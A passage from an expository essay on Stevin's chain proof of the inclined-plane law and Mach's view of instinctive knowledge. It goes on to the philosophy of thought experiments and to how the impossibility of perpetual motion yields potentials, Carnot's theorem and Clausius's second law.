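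Stevin used this kind of reasoning in the second part of his book, on centres of gravity, though not in his argument about the wreath. He held that if two apparent weights differ, some weight must be smaller than their difference. If he could show that the difference was less than any given weight, he concluded that they were equal.

### Taking the loop away

P6 is that the hanging part pulls equally on both sides, so that removing it leaves the chain on the slopes in balance. This holds even though the triangle is lopsided, because the hanging part is supported only at the two ends of the base, which are level. A uniform chain that hangs between two level points has the same shape as its mirror image, so it pulls equally on both ends. The chain bends by different amounts where it meets the two slopes, but a smooth corner changes the direction of a pull, not its strength.

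Stevin's argument requires a level base, as his theorem states. If the right-hand corner were a foot higher than the left, the hanging loop of a chain weighing 2 pounds per foot would pull 2 pounds harder on the right. The whole chain would still balance, but the parts on the slopes would not balance without the loop.

With a level base, let the loop pull with a force T at each end. At the peak, the pull on each side is then the pull of the chain on that slope plus T. These totals are equal, so the pulls of the chain on the two slopes must be equal without T. A chain can pull but cannot push, so it must also stay taut once the loop is removed. It does, and in the example its tension rises from zero at the foot of each side to 6 pounds at the peak.

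### Is the argument circular?

Given the other premises, the law is true if and only if the chain is in balance on every triangle. This equivalence does not by itself mean that Stevin assumed his conclusion, because the premises of every valid proof together contain its conclusion. The important question is whether a person could have good reason to accept the premise that the chain rests before knowing the law.

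The history suggests that the law was not obvious. Descartes declared that everybody who wrote about mechanics knew it, but Pappus and Cardano missed it, and the historians Roux and Festa say that Heron and Leonardo da Vinci did too. Roux and Festa count no more than a handful of writers who had stated the law by the end of the sixteenth century.

A person could also believe the premise together with a false law and not notice the conflict. Cardano's rule does not obviously imply an endlessly running chain. The contradiction appears only after one hangs a chain over two slopes, adds up the pulls and finds 1.9 pounds left over. Someone who believed both would then have to give one up, and would probably be much more willing to give up Cardano's rule.

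There was also evidence for the premise that did not require measuring forces on slopes or knowing a formula for them. *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (2013) attributes the belief that nature forbids perpetual motion machines to the persistent failure of attempts to build one. Each overbalanced wheel that came to a stop was some evidence for the premise. But a finite number of failures cannot prove that all such machines must fail, and friction would have stopped a wheel that was only slightly unbalanced.

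Stevin also used the premise in hydrostatics. To prove that a given mass of water keeps its place within still water, he supposed that it sank. The water that replaced it would be in the same situation and would sink too, and so on for ever, which he again called absurd. Mach quotes this proof beside the one about the wreath. Since the premise also gave Stevin results about water, he probably did not invent it only to obtain the law of the inclined plane.

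Some versions of the premise are closer to the law than others. Torricelli's principle gives the law for two weights after one line of arithmetic, so a person who doubted the law might reasonably doubt the principle too. In his work on pendulums, Christiaan Huygens used the similar principle that weights moved by their own gravity cannot raise their common centre of gravity above its starting height. He defended it as the claim, which nobody had ever denied, that heavy things do not move upwards. Stevin's premise assumes less, because it concerns only a chain that returns to its starting arrangement. It provides no way to compare a small weight that sinks a long way with a large one that rises a little. The ratio comes from the geometry of the triangle and the fact that the spheres are identical.

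The proof can still be circular for some readers. Mach remarked that it is easy to demonstrate within pure mechanics that perpetual motion is impossible. A student who believes the premise only because of such a demonstration has already accepted rules for forces that imply the law of the inclined plane, so Stevin's proof gives that student no new reason to believe the law. Neither Stevin nor the readers he was trying to convince in 1586 had such a demonstration.

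## Why the argument convinces: Mach and the debate on thought experiments

Stevin's first readers had no theory of mechanics from which to prove that a chain will never set itself moving forever. But anyone who pictures the chain tends to accept this at once, and then has to accept an exact law that Pappus and Cardano had missed. Ernst Mach, an Austrian experimental physicist and historian of physics, tried to explain where this confidence comes from and how far it deserves trust. Philosophers still disagree about both questions.

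### Knowledge nobody remembers learning

In *The Science of Mechanics* (English edition 1902, first published in German in 1883), Mach called Stevin's premise "instinctive" knowledge, meaning knowledge that people absorb from experience without analysing it or putting it into words. Everybody has seen thousands of heavy things hang, slide and come to rest. These experiences leave traces in the mind that together imitate the most general features of nature's behaviour, though only a small part of this knowledge ever becomes a clear statement. When Stevin imagined a chain driving itself round, he felt that he had never seen anything of the kind, and his readers feel the same.

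People trust this feeling more than they would trust a measurement. If Stevin had only reported that he had weighed loads on slopes and found a pull of W × h/L, a careful reader would have had reasonable doubts. Stevin might have overlooked something that mattered, and friction on a real slope can hide the difference between Cardano's rule and the correct law.

Mach argued that people want proofs because they know investigators make mistakes, and that they trust instinct more for the same reason. Experimenters decide what to measure and how to interpret it, so their expectations can influence the result. We don't choose what goes into our instinctive knowledge and feel that we have added nothing to it, so we don't suspect our own interpretations as we usually would. This explains why the premise feels safe. It also gives some reason to think that it is safe, since a belief that nobody designed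 cannot be one person's pet theory. The belief could still be wrong, though, if a whole population shares the same gap in its experience.

According to Mach, instinctive knowledge is also mainly negative. We can say what cannot happen more easily than what must, because only the impossible stands out against a mass of vague memories. Few people could say how hard a barrel pulls on a plank at 30 degrees, but everybody knows that it will not roll up the plank by itself. Mach noted elsewhere in the book that it is far easier to see that something has an influence than to say how much. Archimedes never doubted that a weight's distance from the pivot matters, only whether the effect is proportional to the distance. Likewise, everybody could see that a steeper slope needs a stronger pull, and the wrong answers were about the amount.

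On this account, Stevin's achievement was to connect a vague but secure belief about chains with a precise but doubtful statement about slopes. Mach thought that great scientists combine strong instincts of this kind with a great ability to put them into abstract form. He read Stevin's motto, that the wonder is no wonder, in the same way. A small pull holding a heavy load seems marvellous until one sees that otherwise an ordinary chain would move by itself, which would be much stranger.

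In an appendix, Mach wrote that Stevin "experiments in thought". Each triangle with a chain on it is an experiment whose result nobody doubts, so there is no need to carry it out. Mach contrasted this with Archimedes's proof of the lever law, which starts from two equal weights at equal distances from the pivot. Those weights would balance under many rules, including one in which a weight's effect grew with the square of its distance, so the lever law cannot follow from this case without a further assumption. Stevin started from the general claim that a uniform chain stays at rest whatever the shape of the triangle, and only one law of slopes agrees with that claim. Mach concluded that Stevin could have found the law this way without already knowing it.

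### Where instinct fails

Mach warned against making a new mysticism out of instinct, and he used a compass needle to show how instinct can mislead. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current in a straight wire turns a compass needle. If the wire runs directly above the needle and parallel to it, the needle always turns to the same side for a given direction of the current. This is surprising because everything to the east of the needle looks exactly like everything to the west, so it seems that the current could not turn it either way. Mach expected many of his readers to remember the shock of first hearing about the result.

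The principle that equal causes on both sides produce no turn is still true, but the two sides are not alike here. A magnet acts like a coil carrying a current, and in a mirror placed along the needle that current would circle the other way. The reflected needle would therefore have its north pole where the real one has its south pole, although the steel bar looks the same. Mach concluded that instinct is as fallible as conscious reasoning and has value only in areas that we know very well. People knew ropes and weights that well in 1586, but they did not yet have such knowledge of electric currents in 1820.

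Mach also complained that Stevin stopped one step short of a better explanation. According to Mach, the chain stays still because for every body that could sink, an equally heavy one would have to rise equally far, or one twice as heavy half as far. Saying that nothing heavy sinks would be inaccurate, because if the chain moved, many links would sink while others rose to take their places. Someone who knows the general fact about sinking and rising bodies can derive the inclined plane law directly, as Torricelli later did, without the chain. Mach thought the proof seems so ingenious because Stevin left this fact unstated, so that more appears to come out of the argument than went into it.

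In his treatise on pulleys, Stevin stated that the force and the resistance are inversely proportional to the distances they move. Mach credited him with stating this principle before Galileo, and supposed that he distrusted himself too much to extend it to slopes without further support. Stevin probably also held back because he objected to explaining rest by motions that do not happen.

Mach then asked how people could have acquired the instinct, and answered that the general fact produced it. If weights could sink without an equal rise elsewhere, chains and ropes would now and then have run by themselves, and nobody would have grown up feeling that this was impossible. The general fact therefore explains the instinct, and the instinct is evidence for it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature that caused it.

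People cannot remember acquiring instinctive knowledge, so they tend to think they had it before all experience. Mach rejected this, though he allowed that the human race had acquired the most elementary truths before anyone now alive was born. Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, describe his picture of scientific knowledge as inspired by Darwin. Mach thought that instinct must eventually give way to a principle that someone has observed clearly and deliberately. Once people had tested a law directly and often enough, he saw no sense in supporting it with other laws reached by the same kind of observation a little earlier, and he called the wish to do so a mania for demonstration. He admired Stevin's proof as a way of finding the law but did not think it makes the law any more certain today.

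Many people did believe in perpetual motion, which is a difficulty for Mach's account. If common experience teaches that weights cannot drive themselves round, we would not expect Villard de Honnecourt to have drawn an overbalanced wheel. Mach connected the belief with the medieval taste for automata, whose makers hoped to understand life by imitating it outwardly. A simpler explanation may be that inventors never expected an ordinary chain on a block to run by itself, and put their hopes in clever arrangements of swinging hammers, whose behaviour nobody can judge at a glance. Stevin's wreath is too plain to raise such hopes.

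### A principle older than mechanics

Mach (1911) argues in *History and Root of the Principle of the Conservation of Energy* that the conservation of energy is not founded on mechanics. The book is a translation of a lecture he published in 1872, which ten Hagen (2022), in *History as a Tool for Natural Science*, counts among his earliest historical studies. In the 1894 article that repaired Stevin's proof, Mach applied the same idea to the principle that excludes perpetual motion. He argued that this principle could not be a result of mechanics, because it had guided great investigators for three hundred years and they had relied on it while they were still building mechanics.

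One of Mach's examples is an experiment by Galileo, who hung a lead ball on a thread four or five feet long, drew it aside and let it go. The ball swung up on the other side almost to its starting level. Galileo then drove a nail into the wall below the point where the thread hung, so that the thread caught on it and the ball climbed a tighter curve. The ball still rose to the same level. Mach considered this another form of the principle that perpetual motion is impossible. If the ball could climb higher on one path than it had fallen on another, it could fall again from the greater height and gain a little height with every swing. Torricelli similarly assumed that water flowing out of a hole at the bottom of a vessel cannot spurt higher than the surface of the water inside, and this led him to his law for the speed of the outflow.

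Mach's most surprising example comes from Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who based his *Analytical Mechanics* on a general rule for equilibrium, the principle of virtual velocities. To apply it, one imagines any tiny movement the system could make and multiplies each force by the distance its point of application moves in the direction of the force, counting movement against the force as negative. The system is in equilibrium if the products add up to zero or less for every such movement.

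Lagrange proved this by replacing all the forces with a single weight on a cord. In the lever described earlier, 6 pounds hang 2 feet to the left of the pivot and 4 pounds hang 3 feet to the right. The two weights can be replaced by pulleys between each of these points and the floor, with one cord running through all of them and a 1-pound weight on its free end. Every strand of the cord then pulls with 1 pound, so six strands on the left pull as hard as the 6-pound weight, and four on the right pull as hard as the 4-pound weight.

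If the beam tips so that the left-hand point sinks 2 millimetres, the right-hand point rises 3. The six strands on the left each shorten by 2 millimetres, which frees 12 millimetres of cord. The four on the right each lengthen by 3 millimetres and use up the same 12, so the 1-pound weight stays where it was. Since the movement would not lower the weight, the weight cannot cause it, and the beam balances.

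This last step assumes that heavy bodies do not rise by themselves, which Mach identified with Huygens's version of the excluded perpetual motion. Lagrange had called that version precarious and was pleased when James Bernoulli avoided it by using the law of the lever, but Lagrange's own proof needed it. The proof also assumes the exchange of force for distance, which is already present in every pulley, since one pound can hold 6 pounds on six strands only because it moves six times as far. In his history of mechanics, Mach therefore denied that Lagrange had proved the principle, though he granted that the pulleys show how much the simple and complicated cases have in common. Mach had found the proof insipid as a student, but after studying its history he could not imagine a more beautiful one.

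If the conviction did not come from mechanics, it must have another source, and Mach traced it to both experience and logic. We learn from experience that some quantities depend on others. For example, pushing a piston into a cylinder of gas reduces the volume and makes the cylinder feel warmer. We also learn that such changes can be reversed. Suppose, then, that one group of quantities completely determines a second group. Whenever the first group returns to its old values, so must the second. A process that repeatedly restores the first group therefore cannot leave a lasting change in the second. If the second group consists of mechanical quantities, such as speeds or the heights of weights, perpetual motion is impossible.

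In Stevin's case, this means that the arrangement of the chain would have to determine its speed. Under Cardano's rule it would not, because the chain would be moving faster each time its links came back to the same places. But somebody who believes in self-moving chains can deny that the arrangement determines the speed. Mach admitted that his argument is circular, but replied that the two ideas, though logically connected, direct attention to different sides of the matter. That is a weak defence of a proof, though it may well describe why people find perpetual motion absurd. They expect nature to be regular, and a chain that returns to the same arrangement at a higher speed violates that expectation.

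Mach's third root, which he called formal, belongs only to the modern principle of energy. It is the wish to picture work as a kind of substance that changes its form but never its amount. He considered this picture convenient but unnecessary, since one can exclude perpetual motion without the concept of work, as Stevin did.

### Whewell's fundamental conviction

William Whewell, who published his account before Mach, also held that the premise is older than any proof of it. In *Prelude to the Epoch of Galileo*, he traced the impossibility of perpetual motion to "fundamental convictions" rather than to a summary of forgotten experience. These convictions inevitably accompany our ideas about mechanics, whether or not anyone turns them into axioms. The one behind Stevin's proof is that weight tends to produce equilibrium. On this view, someone who thinks that a chain could circle for ever by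 its own weight has misunderstood what weight is.

Mach and Whewell could both explain why Stevin's readers agreed so readily. But the instinct Mach appeals to can be wrong in unfamiliar territory, whereas a conviction that belongs to the very idea of weight, as Whewell has it, should hold wherever there are weights. Later physics is awkward for Whewell's view. The Moon falls towards the Earth under its own weight, in the sense that gravity continually bends its path, but it never comes to rest.

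Some forces do drive things round in circles. In 1821 Michael Faraday made one end of a magnet travel continuously round a wire that carried a current. The battery supplied the work, but the motion shows that a force with no tendency to produce equilibrium is easy to conceive and exists. Gravity might have been such a force. We know from the way heavy things behave that it is not, which supports Mach.

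### Arguments, insights and imagination

Philosophers now discuss Stevin's proof as a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes thought experiments as devices of the imagination for investigating the nature of things. An older entry in the encyclopedia, *Thought Experiment*, explains the puzzle of how anyone can learn something new about nature without new observations.

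John Norton argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments presented as a vivid picture or story. In *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002), he maintains that they start from what we already know about the world, sometimes without our noticing that we know it, and draw out its consequences. He also points out that they can go wrong, and that some are contradicted by other thought experiments, so vividness cannot be what makes them reliable. Norton thinks a reliable thought experiment must follow a logic, most likely the familiar logic of deduction or induction.

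He considers Stevin's argument a good deductive one. Rowbottom quotes his short version in *Intuitions in Science*: the arrangement is as Stevin described it, and perpetual motion is impossible, so the chain is in equilibrium.

In *Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?*, James Robert Brown argues that at least a few thought experiments do not rely on observation, even implicitly. He takes laws of nature to be links between general properties, such as having mass and taking up space, and believes that the mind can sometimes grasp such a link directly. He finds this only in thought experiments that refute an old theory and establish a new one at the same time, which he calls Platonic.

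Brown does not put Stevin's thought experiment in this class, because he thinks it establishes a law without refuting anything. He begins with an open chain lying over two slopes and asks whether it will slip left, slip right or stay where it is. Then he adds the hanging links, and the answer becomes obvious. He calls the impossibility of perpetual motion central to the argument.

Rowbottom objects that Brown's classification depends on historical accident, since any proof of a new law also counts against the theories that conflict with it. Stevin's proof, for example, counts against Cardano's rule. Rowbottom's main objection is that Brown never explains how the mind perceives a link between two properties that might not have been linked. An empiricist can at least say that people notice the properties occurring together.

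Tamar Gendler's position lies between these two. Her main example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If a heavy stone fell faster than a light one, tying them together should slow the heavy stone down, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and so should fall faster still. One can write this out as an argument, but a stubborn opponent could escape it, for instance by denying that two stones tied together have any definite speed. Gendler argues that someone who imagines the stones sees that this escape does not work by drawing on knowledge they had never put into statements, and that the written argument alone would not have convinced them.

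Marco Buzzoni, whom Rowbottom quotes, makes a similar claim about Stevin. He holds that people first accept the proof by imagining the apparatus and following the few steps, and that this is why they can write it out as an argument. If the written argument turned out to be invalid, they would blame the way it was written out. Critics have responded in roughly this way. They have found gaps in Stevin's treatment of friction, of the spaces between the spheres and of the hanging loop, and each time they have repaired the proof while keeping the chain of spheres.

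None of these views has won general acceptance. The *Introduction* (2018) to a group of journal papers on the subject says that neither Brown nor Norton could convince anyone. Outside philosophy, *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) adopts Norton's view in a proposal for research on how people use computers.

### The six premises again

Norton's short version of the proof mentions only the arrangement and P5, which are not enough to show that the chain stays at rest. Even if no chain can run for ever, this one might move for a few seconds and stop. Rowbottom cites Ronald Laymon, who wrote the proof out in logical symbols and needed a step from "there is no perpetual motion" to "the chain is in equilibrium". In the symbolic version this step is labelled a logical fact, but it depends on how chains behave. P2, P3 and P4 supply what is missing: the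 heavier side sinks, a shift by one place restores the arrangement, and the same arrangement has the same effect.

With these premises added, the argument is valid. Rowbottom suspects that a reader who brings in enough physics to make it valid has also brought in the inclined plane law. This does not seem right, because none of the three premises gives a rule for slopes, and Cardano could have accepted them all.

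Norton is therefore right that Stevin's proof can be written as a deductive argument. But this does not explain why anyone should believe its conclusion, since a valid argument justifies its conclusion only if its premises are justified. Stuart argues in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments* that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, the logical form of a thought experiment never justifies it in any deep sense. We therefore still need to explain how people know the six premises, and the explanation is not the same for all of them.

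P3 is a matter of geometry and counting, and P2 nearly follows from what Stevin meant by equal apparent weight, so neither needs much explaining. P4 is the best candidate for something we know without experience, since it is hard to imagine giving up the idea that the same causes have the same effects. But to use it, we must know which features of the arrangement count as causes. Rowbottom asks why the motion could not warm the spheres until they melted. They would then not be in the same state when they came round, and we know only from experience of heavy things that nothing of this kind matters here.

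P1 and P6 depend on the same kind of judgement. P6 is the claim that the hanging loop pulls equally on both ends, and Mach justified it with the single word "symmetrical". This kind of reasoning fails for the compass needle, but it works for the loop because a link's weight does not depend on which way the link faces. Anyone can check this by hanging a chain between two spring balances and comparing the readings.

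P5 exists in two versions, one that derives the chain's rest from the absurdity of perpetual motion and one that assumes it directly. Mach used the first on one page and the second on the next, where he called the chain's rest the assumption from which Stevin started. Rowbottom reports that he was sure the chain would stay still before he had thought about perpetual motion, and he attributes this to experience of similar things, such as a coat hanging on a peg.

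The belief about this particular chain is more convincing than the general ban on perpetual motion, but it has less evidence behind it. Friction helps hold a real chain on a real block, just as it helps hold a coat on its peg. The general ban is based on a much wider range of cases, including water and wheels. Gendler's account helps explain why the picture of the chain persuades people so quickly. Making the premises explicit, as Norton demands, shows that the picture persuades partly because of our experience of friction, which the proof is supposed to leave out.

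Rowbottom concludes that a thought experiment is an "argument pump", an imagined situation from which different people can draw different arguments. He compares it to a real experiment, whose result scientists may accept while disagreeing about what it shows. Michael Bishop had defended a similar view using the example of a debate between Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr. Einstein described an imaginary device that he thought refuted Bohr, and the next day Bohr used the same device to show that Einstein was wrong. Bishop argued that if the thought experiment were simply Einstein's argument, Bohr would have answered the argument by repeating it. Norton replied that there were two very similar thought experiments, one in classical space and time and the other in the space and time of relativity.

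Whether Stevin's wreath is one thought experiment or several depends partly on how we count. Still, distinguishing the picture from the arguments drawn from it helps us assess objections to the proof. Dijksterhuis's objection to calling endless motion absurd counts against Stevin's original argument, but not against the one based on Whewell's answer, which does not involve endless motion.

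## How an impossibility yields a quantity

Stevin's wreath suggests a general argument that shows how the claim that something cannot happen can lead to an exact number. The argument needs only two ideas, closed cycles and reversibility. A closed cycle is a series of changes that brings a system back to exactly its starting state. A change is reversible if it can run backwards through the same states, with every gain becoming an equal loss and every loss an equal gain. For example, if a descending weight yields 10 foot-pounds of work reversibly, then 10 foot-pounds are enough to raise it back to its starting height.

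### Two routes between the same states

In a diagram, two curved lines, one above the other, run from point A on the left to point B on the right. The points stand for two states of a system, such as a weight on a roof and the same weight on the ground. Each line stands for a reversible way of getting from A to B. The upper route yields U units of work and the lower route yields L.

Suppose a system goes from A to B by the upper route and comes back by the lower one. The way out yields U and the way back uses up L, so the round trip yields U − L. The system is back in its starting state, so if no closed cycle yields a gain, U − L cannot be greater than zero. The round trip in the other direction yields L − U, which cannot be greater than zero either. Both statements hold only if U = L.

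Every reversible route from A to B therefore yields the same work, however much the routes differ along the way. This makes it possible to give each state a value. Pick any state O as the zero point, and let V(A) be the work that the system yields on a reversible route from A to O. One such route passes through B, so V(A) is the yield from A to B plus V(B). In other words,

yield from A to B = V(A) − V(B).

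V is a potential, which means that it depends only on the present state and that its differences give the gain or loss in any reversible change. Choosing another zero point shifts every value equally and leaves the differences unchanged. Conversely, if a potential exists, a reversible cycle that starts and ends at A yields V(A) − V(A), which is zero.

The proof requires reversibility. Dragging a crate around on a rough floor never yields any work, so no closed cycle gives a gain. Yet a long route takes more work than a short one, so there is no potential. If only the lower route is reversible, half of the proof still holds. U − L cannot be positive, so an irreversible route never yields more work than a reversible one.

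The state must also include everything that changes. Faraday's magnet returns to its starting place each time it circles the wire, but the battery runs down a little, so the cycle is not closed.

This shows only that the yields are equal. To find their size, we need one route whose yield is easy to calculate, and the answer then holds for all the others. In the chain proof, the vertical side is the easy case because a sphere there pulls with its whole weight.

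### Water within water

Stevin also used his premise to prove that still water keeps its place, but the proof works only if the water is the same everywhere. Water in a pan on a stove circulates because the fire keeps making the bottom layer warmer and lighter than the rest.

Mach wrote that Stevin derived all the principles of hydrostatics from this result, obvious as it sounds. In doing so, Stevin developed another idea that Mach considered very fruitful for later mechanics, that adding rigid connections to a system in equilibrium does not disturb it. A cubic foot of water weighs about 62 pounds. Since it stays where it is, the water around it must hold it up with a force of 62 pounds. If this cubic foot became rigid without changing its size or weight, it would still stay put, and the surrounding water would push on its surface in the same way. That push cannot depend on what is inside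 the surface, so a block of stone of the same size gets the same 62 pounds of support, which is Archimedes's principle. If the stone weighs 150 pounds, a rope has to hold only 88.

The two-route argument gives the pressure at any depth. Suppose a wide tank holds water 10 feet deep. We skim a cubic foot of water off the top, lower it outside the tank on a rope, and force it back in through a valve at the bottom. The water weighs 62 pounds, so lowering it yields 620 foot-pounds. If the pressure at the bottom is p pounds per square foot, forcing the water in takes p foot-pounds of work. Afterwards the tank is as it was, because one cubic foot of water is like another, so the net gain, 620 − p, cannot be positive. We can also let the water out at the bottom, hoist it up and pour it in at the top, so p − 620 cannot be positive either. The pressure is therefore 620 pounds per square foot.

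This calculation does not depend on the shape of the tank. A narrow pipe 10 feet high produces the same pressure at its foot as a lake 10 feet deep.

### Feynman's lifting machines

In *Conservation of Energy*, a chapter in the first volume of his *Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman used the same kind of argument to derive the potential energy of a raised weight. He considered machines that lift one weight by lowering another and assumed that, with nothing supplied from outside, no such machine can return to its original condition and leave a weight higher than before.

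Suppose a reversible machine raises 3 pounds by a distance X whenever it lowers 1 pound by a foot, and another machine could raise the 3 pounds an inch further. We could use the second machine to lower the 1-pound weight and raise the 3 pounds, then let the 3 pounds do useful work as they fell through the extra inch. Running the reversible machine backwards would then lower the 3 pounds the remaining distance X and raise the 1-pound weight back up its foot. Both machines would be ready to start again, and we would have gained useful work without using anything up. Since this is impossible, no machine can lift higher than a reversible one, and all reversible machines that lift 3 pounds with 1 lift them equally far, whatever levers and wheels they contain.

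Feynman found X with a set of shelves. Three 1-pound balls lie in a fixed rack, one at floor level, one at height X and one at 2X. Beside the rack stands the machine's lifting platform, which has places for balls at the same three heights. A fourth ball sits on a stage a foot above the floor. The steps are as follows:

1. Roll the three balls sideways onto the platform. This takes no work, because no ball changes height.
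2. Let the machine lower the fourth ball to the floor and raise the platform by X. The three balls are now at X, 2X and 3X.
3. Roll them sideways back into the rack.

There are balls at X and 2X, as there were at the start. In effect, one ball has gone from the floor to 3X, and another has gone from the stage to the floor. If 3X were more than a foot, we could lower the top ball to the stage, gain some work, put the ball from the floor into the bottom of the rack, and begin again. So 3X is not more than a foot. Running the procedure backwards shows that it is not less. X is therefore a third of a foot, or 4 inches.

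The trick resembles Stevin's. Each of several identical bodies moves up one place, and most of the arrangement looks unchanged.

In general, a pound that sinks a foot can raise p pounds by 1/p of a foot. A reversible machine therefore leaves the sum of each weight times its height unchanged. Physicists call weight times height gravitational potential energy. Feynman applied this idea to a screw jack with ten threads to the inch and a handle 20 inches long. Raising a ton by an inch takes ten turns, which move the end of the handle about 1,260 inches. Without friction, a push of 2,000/1,260, or about 1.6 pounds, is enough, but a real jack needs several times more.

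The derivation assumes that a ball weighs the same on every shelf. On a rack thousands of miles high it would not, since gravity weakens with distance from the Earth. Feynman pointed out that the formula then fails while conservation of energy still holds. For example, lifting a body from the ground to a height of one Earth radius takes only half as much energy as its surface weight times the height. The two-route argument still shows that a potential exists, but we have to calculate the easy route differently.

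Feynman also used weight times height to find the counterweight that balances a body on a slope 5 feet long and 3 feet high. When the body climbs the whole slope, it rises 3 feet and the counterweight sinks 5, so the two balance if the counterweight is 3/5 as heavy as the body. He then told his students that Stevin's chain gives the same answer even more brilliantly.

He did not want the students to trust such reasoning too far. He called it very beautiful but added that perhaps it is not true, because perpetual motion might be possible and nature may not match our arguments. Experiments had to decide whether the result was right, and they support it.

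### Carnot's engines

Feynman modelled his argument on one by Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer who published a short book on steam engines in 1824. Carnot wanted to know whether engineers could improve the steam engine without limit, and whether air or alcohol vapour would work better than steam. Testing engines could not have answered these questions, since someone might always build a better one.

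Carnot noticed that every steam engine takes heat from a furnace and passes it to a cold condenser. He compared this to a mill, in which water does work by falling from a higher level to a lower one. Heat that flows directly from a hot body to a cold one does no work, so in the best engine, bodies of different temperatures never touch.

His ideal engine is a cylinder of gas with a piston. The gas first expands while touching the hot body, which keeps it hot. It then expands further, touching neither body, until it has cooled to the temperature of the cold body. Next, the piston compresses the gas while the cold body carries off its heat. Finally, the piston compresses the gas with neither body touching it, until it is as hot and dense as at the start. The gas is hotter while it expands than while it contracts, so it pushes harder on the way out, and each cycle yields work. The engine can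 also run backwards, using up work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

Suppose that a reversible engine yields 100 units of work when 600 units of heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, and that a rival engine yields 120 units from the same heat. The rival can use 100 of its 120 units to drive the reversible engine backwards, which returns the 600 units of heat to the hot body. Each cycle then leaves both bodies unchanged and produces 20 units of work. Carnot called such a creation of work inadmissible. Therefore no engine can yield more work than a reversible one from the same heat, and the greatest possible yield depends only on the two temperatures and the amount of heat.

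Carnot expected the objection that perpetual motion might be impossible for levers and pulleys but possible with heat or electricity. Mach quotes his reply that heat and electricity can hardly be anything other than motions of bodies and must obey the laws of mechanics. Mach thought the argument did not need this support, because once one accepts that natural processes are connected, it makes no difference whether an engine breaks the laws of mechanics directly or indirectly through heat.

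Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the notion of a reversible process internally contradictory, because everything in it must be in unchanging balance while the process goes forward. Gas at exactly the temperature of the hot body, for example, would take no heat from it. The theorem does not need such a process, though. A real engine might yield 99 units of work from a certain amount of heat and need 101 units to carry the same heat back. A rival that yielded 102 could drive it in reverse with 1 unit left over, so no rival can yield more than 101. The two numbers get closer together as the engine works more slowly and carefully.

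### Clausius changes the excluded event

Carnot wrongly assumed in his proof that all 600 units of heat arrive at the cold body, the way all the water that enters a mill comes out at the bottom. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, still described the theory as resting on a generally admitted axiom when he presented *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* in January 1849. But James Joule had been showing since 1843 that friction produces heat in proportion to the work done against it. He eventually found that the work needed to raise 425 kilograms by a metre warms a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. If work can become heat, we should expect heat to disappear when an engine produces work.

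If we measure heat and work in the same units, the reversible engine takes in 600 units of heat, turns 100 into work and passes on 500. The rival takes in 600, turns 120 into work and passes on 480. When the rival drives the reversible engine backwards, the hot body neither gains nor loses heat, but the cold body receives 480 units and gives up 500. The 20 surplus units of work come from the 20 units of heat that the cold body has lost. An engine like this could drive a ship by cooling the sea. It creates no energy, so the premise that nobody can get work from nothing does not exclude it.

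The numbers show that excluding perpetual motion is too weak a premise to prove Carnot's theorem without the false assumption that heat is never lost. Mach therefore claimed too much when he wrote that Carnot's conclusion needs only this premise and no assumption about the nature of heat.

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius, in *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850), repaired the proof by treating a different event as impossible. He compared engines that produce equal amounts of work. To produce 100 units, the rival needs only 500 units of heat and passes on 400. This work drives the reversible engine backwards, which takes 500 units of heat from the cold body and delivers 600 to the hot one. No work is left over, and the only change is that 100 units of heat have moved from the cold body to the hot one. Clausius objected that heat everywhere tends to even out differences of temperature,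 and so passes from warmer bodies to colder ones. A refrigerator moves heat the other way only because something supplies it with work.

This change let Clausius keep what he considered the essential part of Carnot's theory and drop the claim that no heat is lost. His new premise became known as the second law of thermodynamics. It has its own evidence and does not follow from the conservation of energy.

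To get a number, Clausius used the freedom that the theorem provides. Since all reversible engines do equally well, it is enough to calculate one of them, and an engine filled with an ordinary gas is the easiest. Measure temperature from absolute zero, 273 degrees below the melting point of ice on the Celsius scale. The largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is then

(T₁ − T₂) / T₁,

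where T₁ is the temperature of the hot body and T₂ that of the cold one. An engine that turns 100 units out of 600 into work could be running between 360 and 300 degrees, which are 87 °C and 27 °C. Steam, air and alcohol vapour all have the same limit of one sixth at these temperatures.

Clausius also showed that the heat in a body is not a potential. Before 1850, physicists commonly assumed that a gas at a given temperature and volume contains a definite amount of heat, however it got there. Suppose 4 grams of helium go from 300 degrees absolute to 600 degrees and twice the volume. Warming the gas takes about 3,740 joules at either volume. Expanding it at a steady temperature also takes heat, because the gas does work on the piston and would otherwise cool. The expansion takes 1,730 joules at 300 degrees but 3,460 at 600 degrees, where the pressure is twice as high. The total is 5,470 joules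 if the expansion comes first and 7,200 if the warming comes first.

Two other quantities do not depend on the route. If we subtract the work the gas does from the heat it takes in, we get 3,740 joules on both routes, which is the change in its energy. If we divide each portion of heat by the temperature at which it enters, the two expansions contribute the same amount, since 1,730/300 equals 3,460/600. The sum of these quotients is the change in what Clausius later named entropy. Energy is the potential that corresponds to the impossibility of getting work from nothing, and entropy is the one that corresponds to the impossibility of heat passing by itself from cold to hot.

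Carnot's comparison with a mill works if entropy corresponds to the water. Mach remarked that one could still think of heat as a substance, provided that the quantity of heat is the energy of this substance rather than its amount. In the engine above, the entropy entering is 600/360 and the entropy leaving is 500/300, both equal to 1⅔. This entropy passes to a temperature 60 degrees lower, and 1⅔ × 60 is 100, the work that the engine yields. The work from water in a mill is likewise its weight times its fall.

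### Ice under pressure

Carnot's theory led to a prediction about ice before its mistake was corrected. In *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849), the Scottish engineer James Thomson wrote that his brother William had told him that, according to Carnot's principles, a purely mechanical process could turn water at its freezing point into ice with no net input of work. James at first thought this impossible, because water expands when it freezes, so the ice could push up a piston and produce work from nothing.

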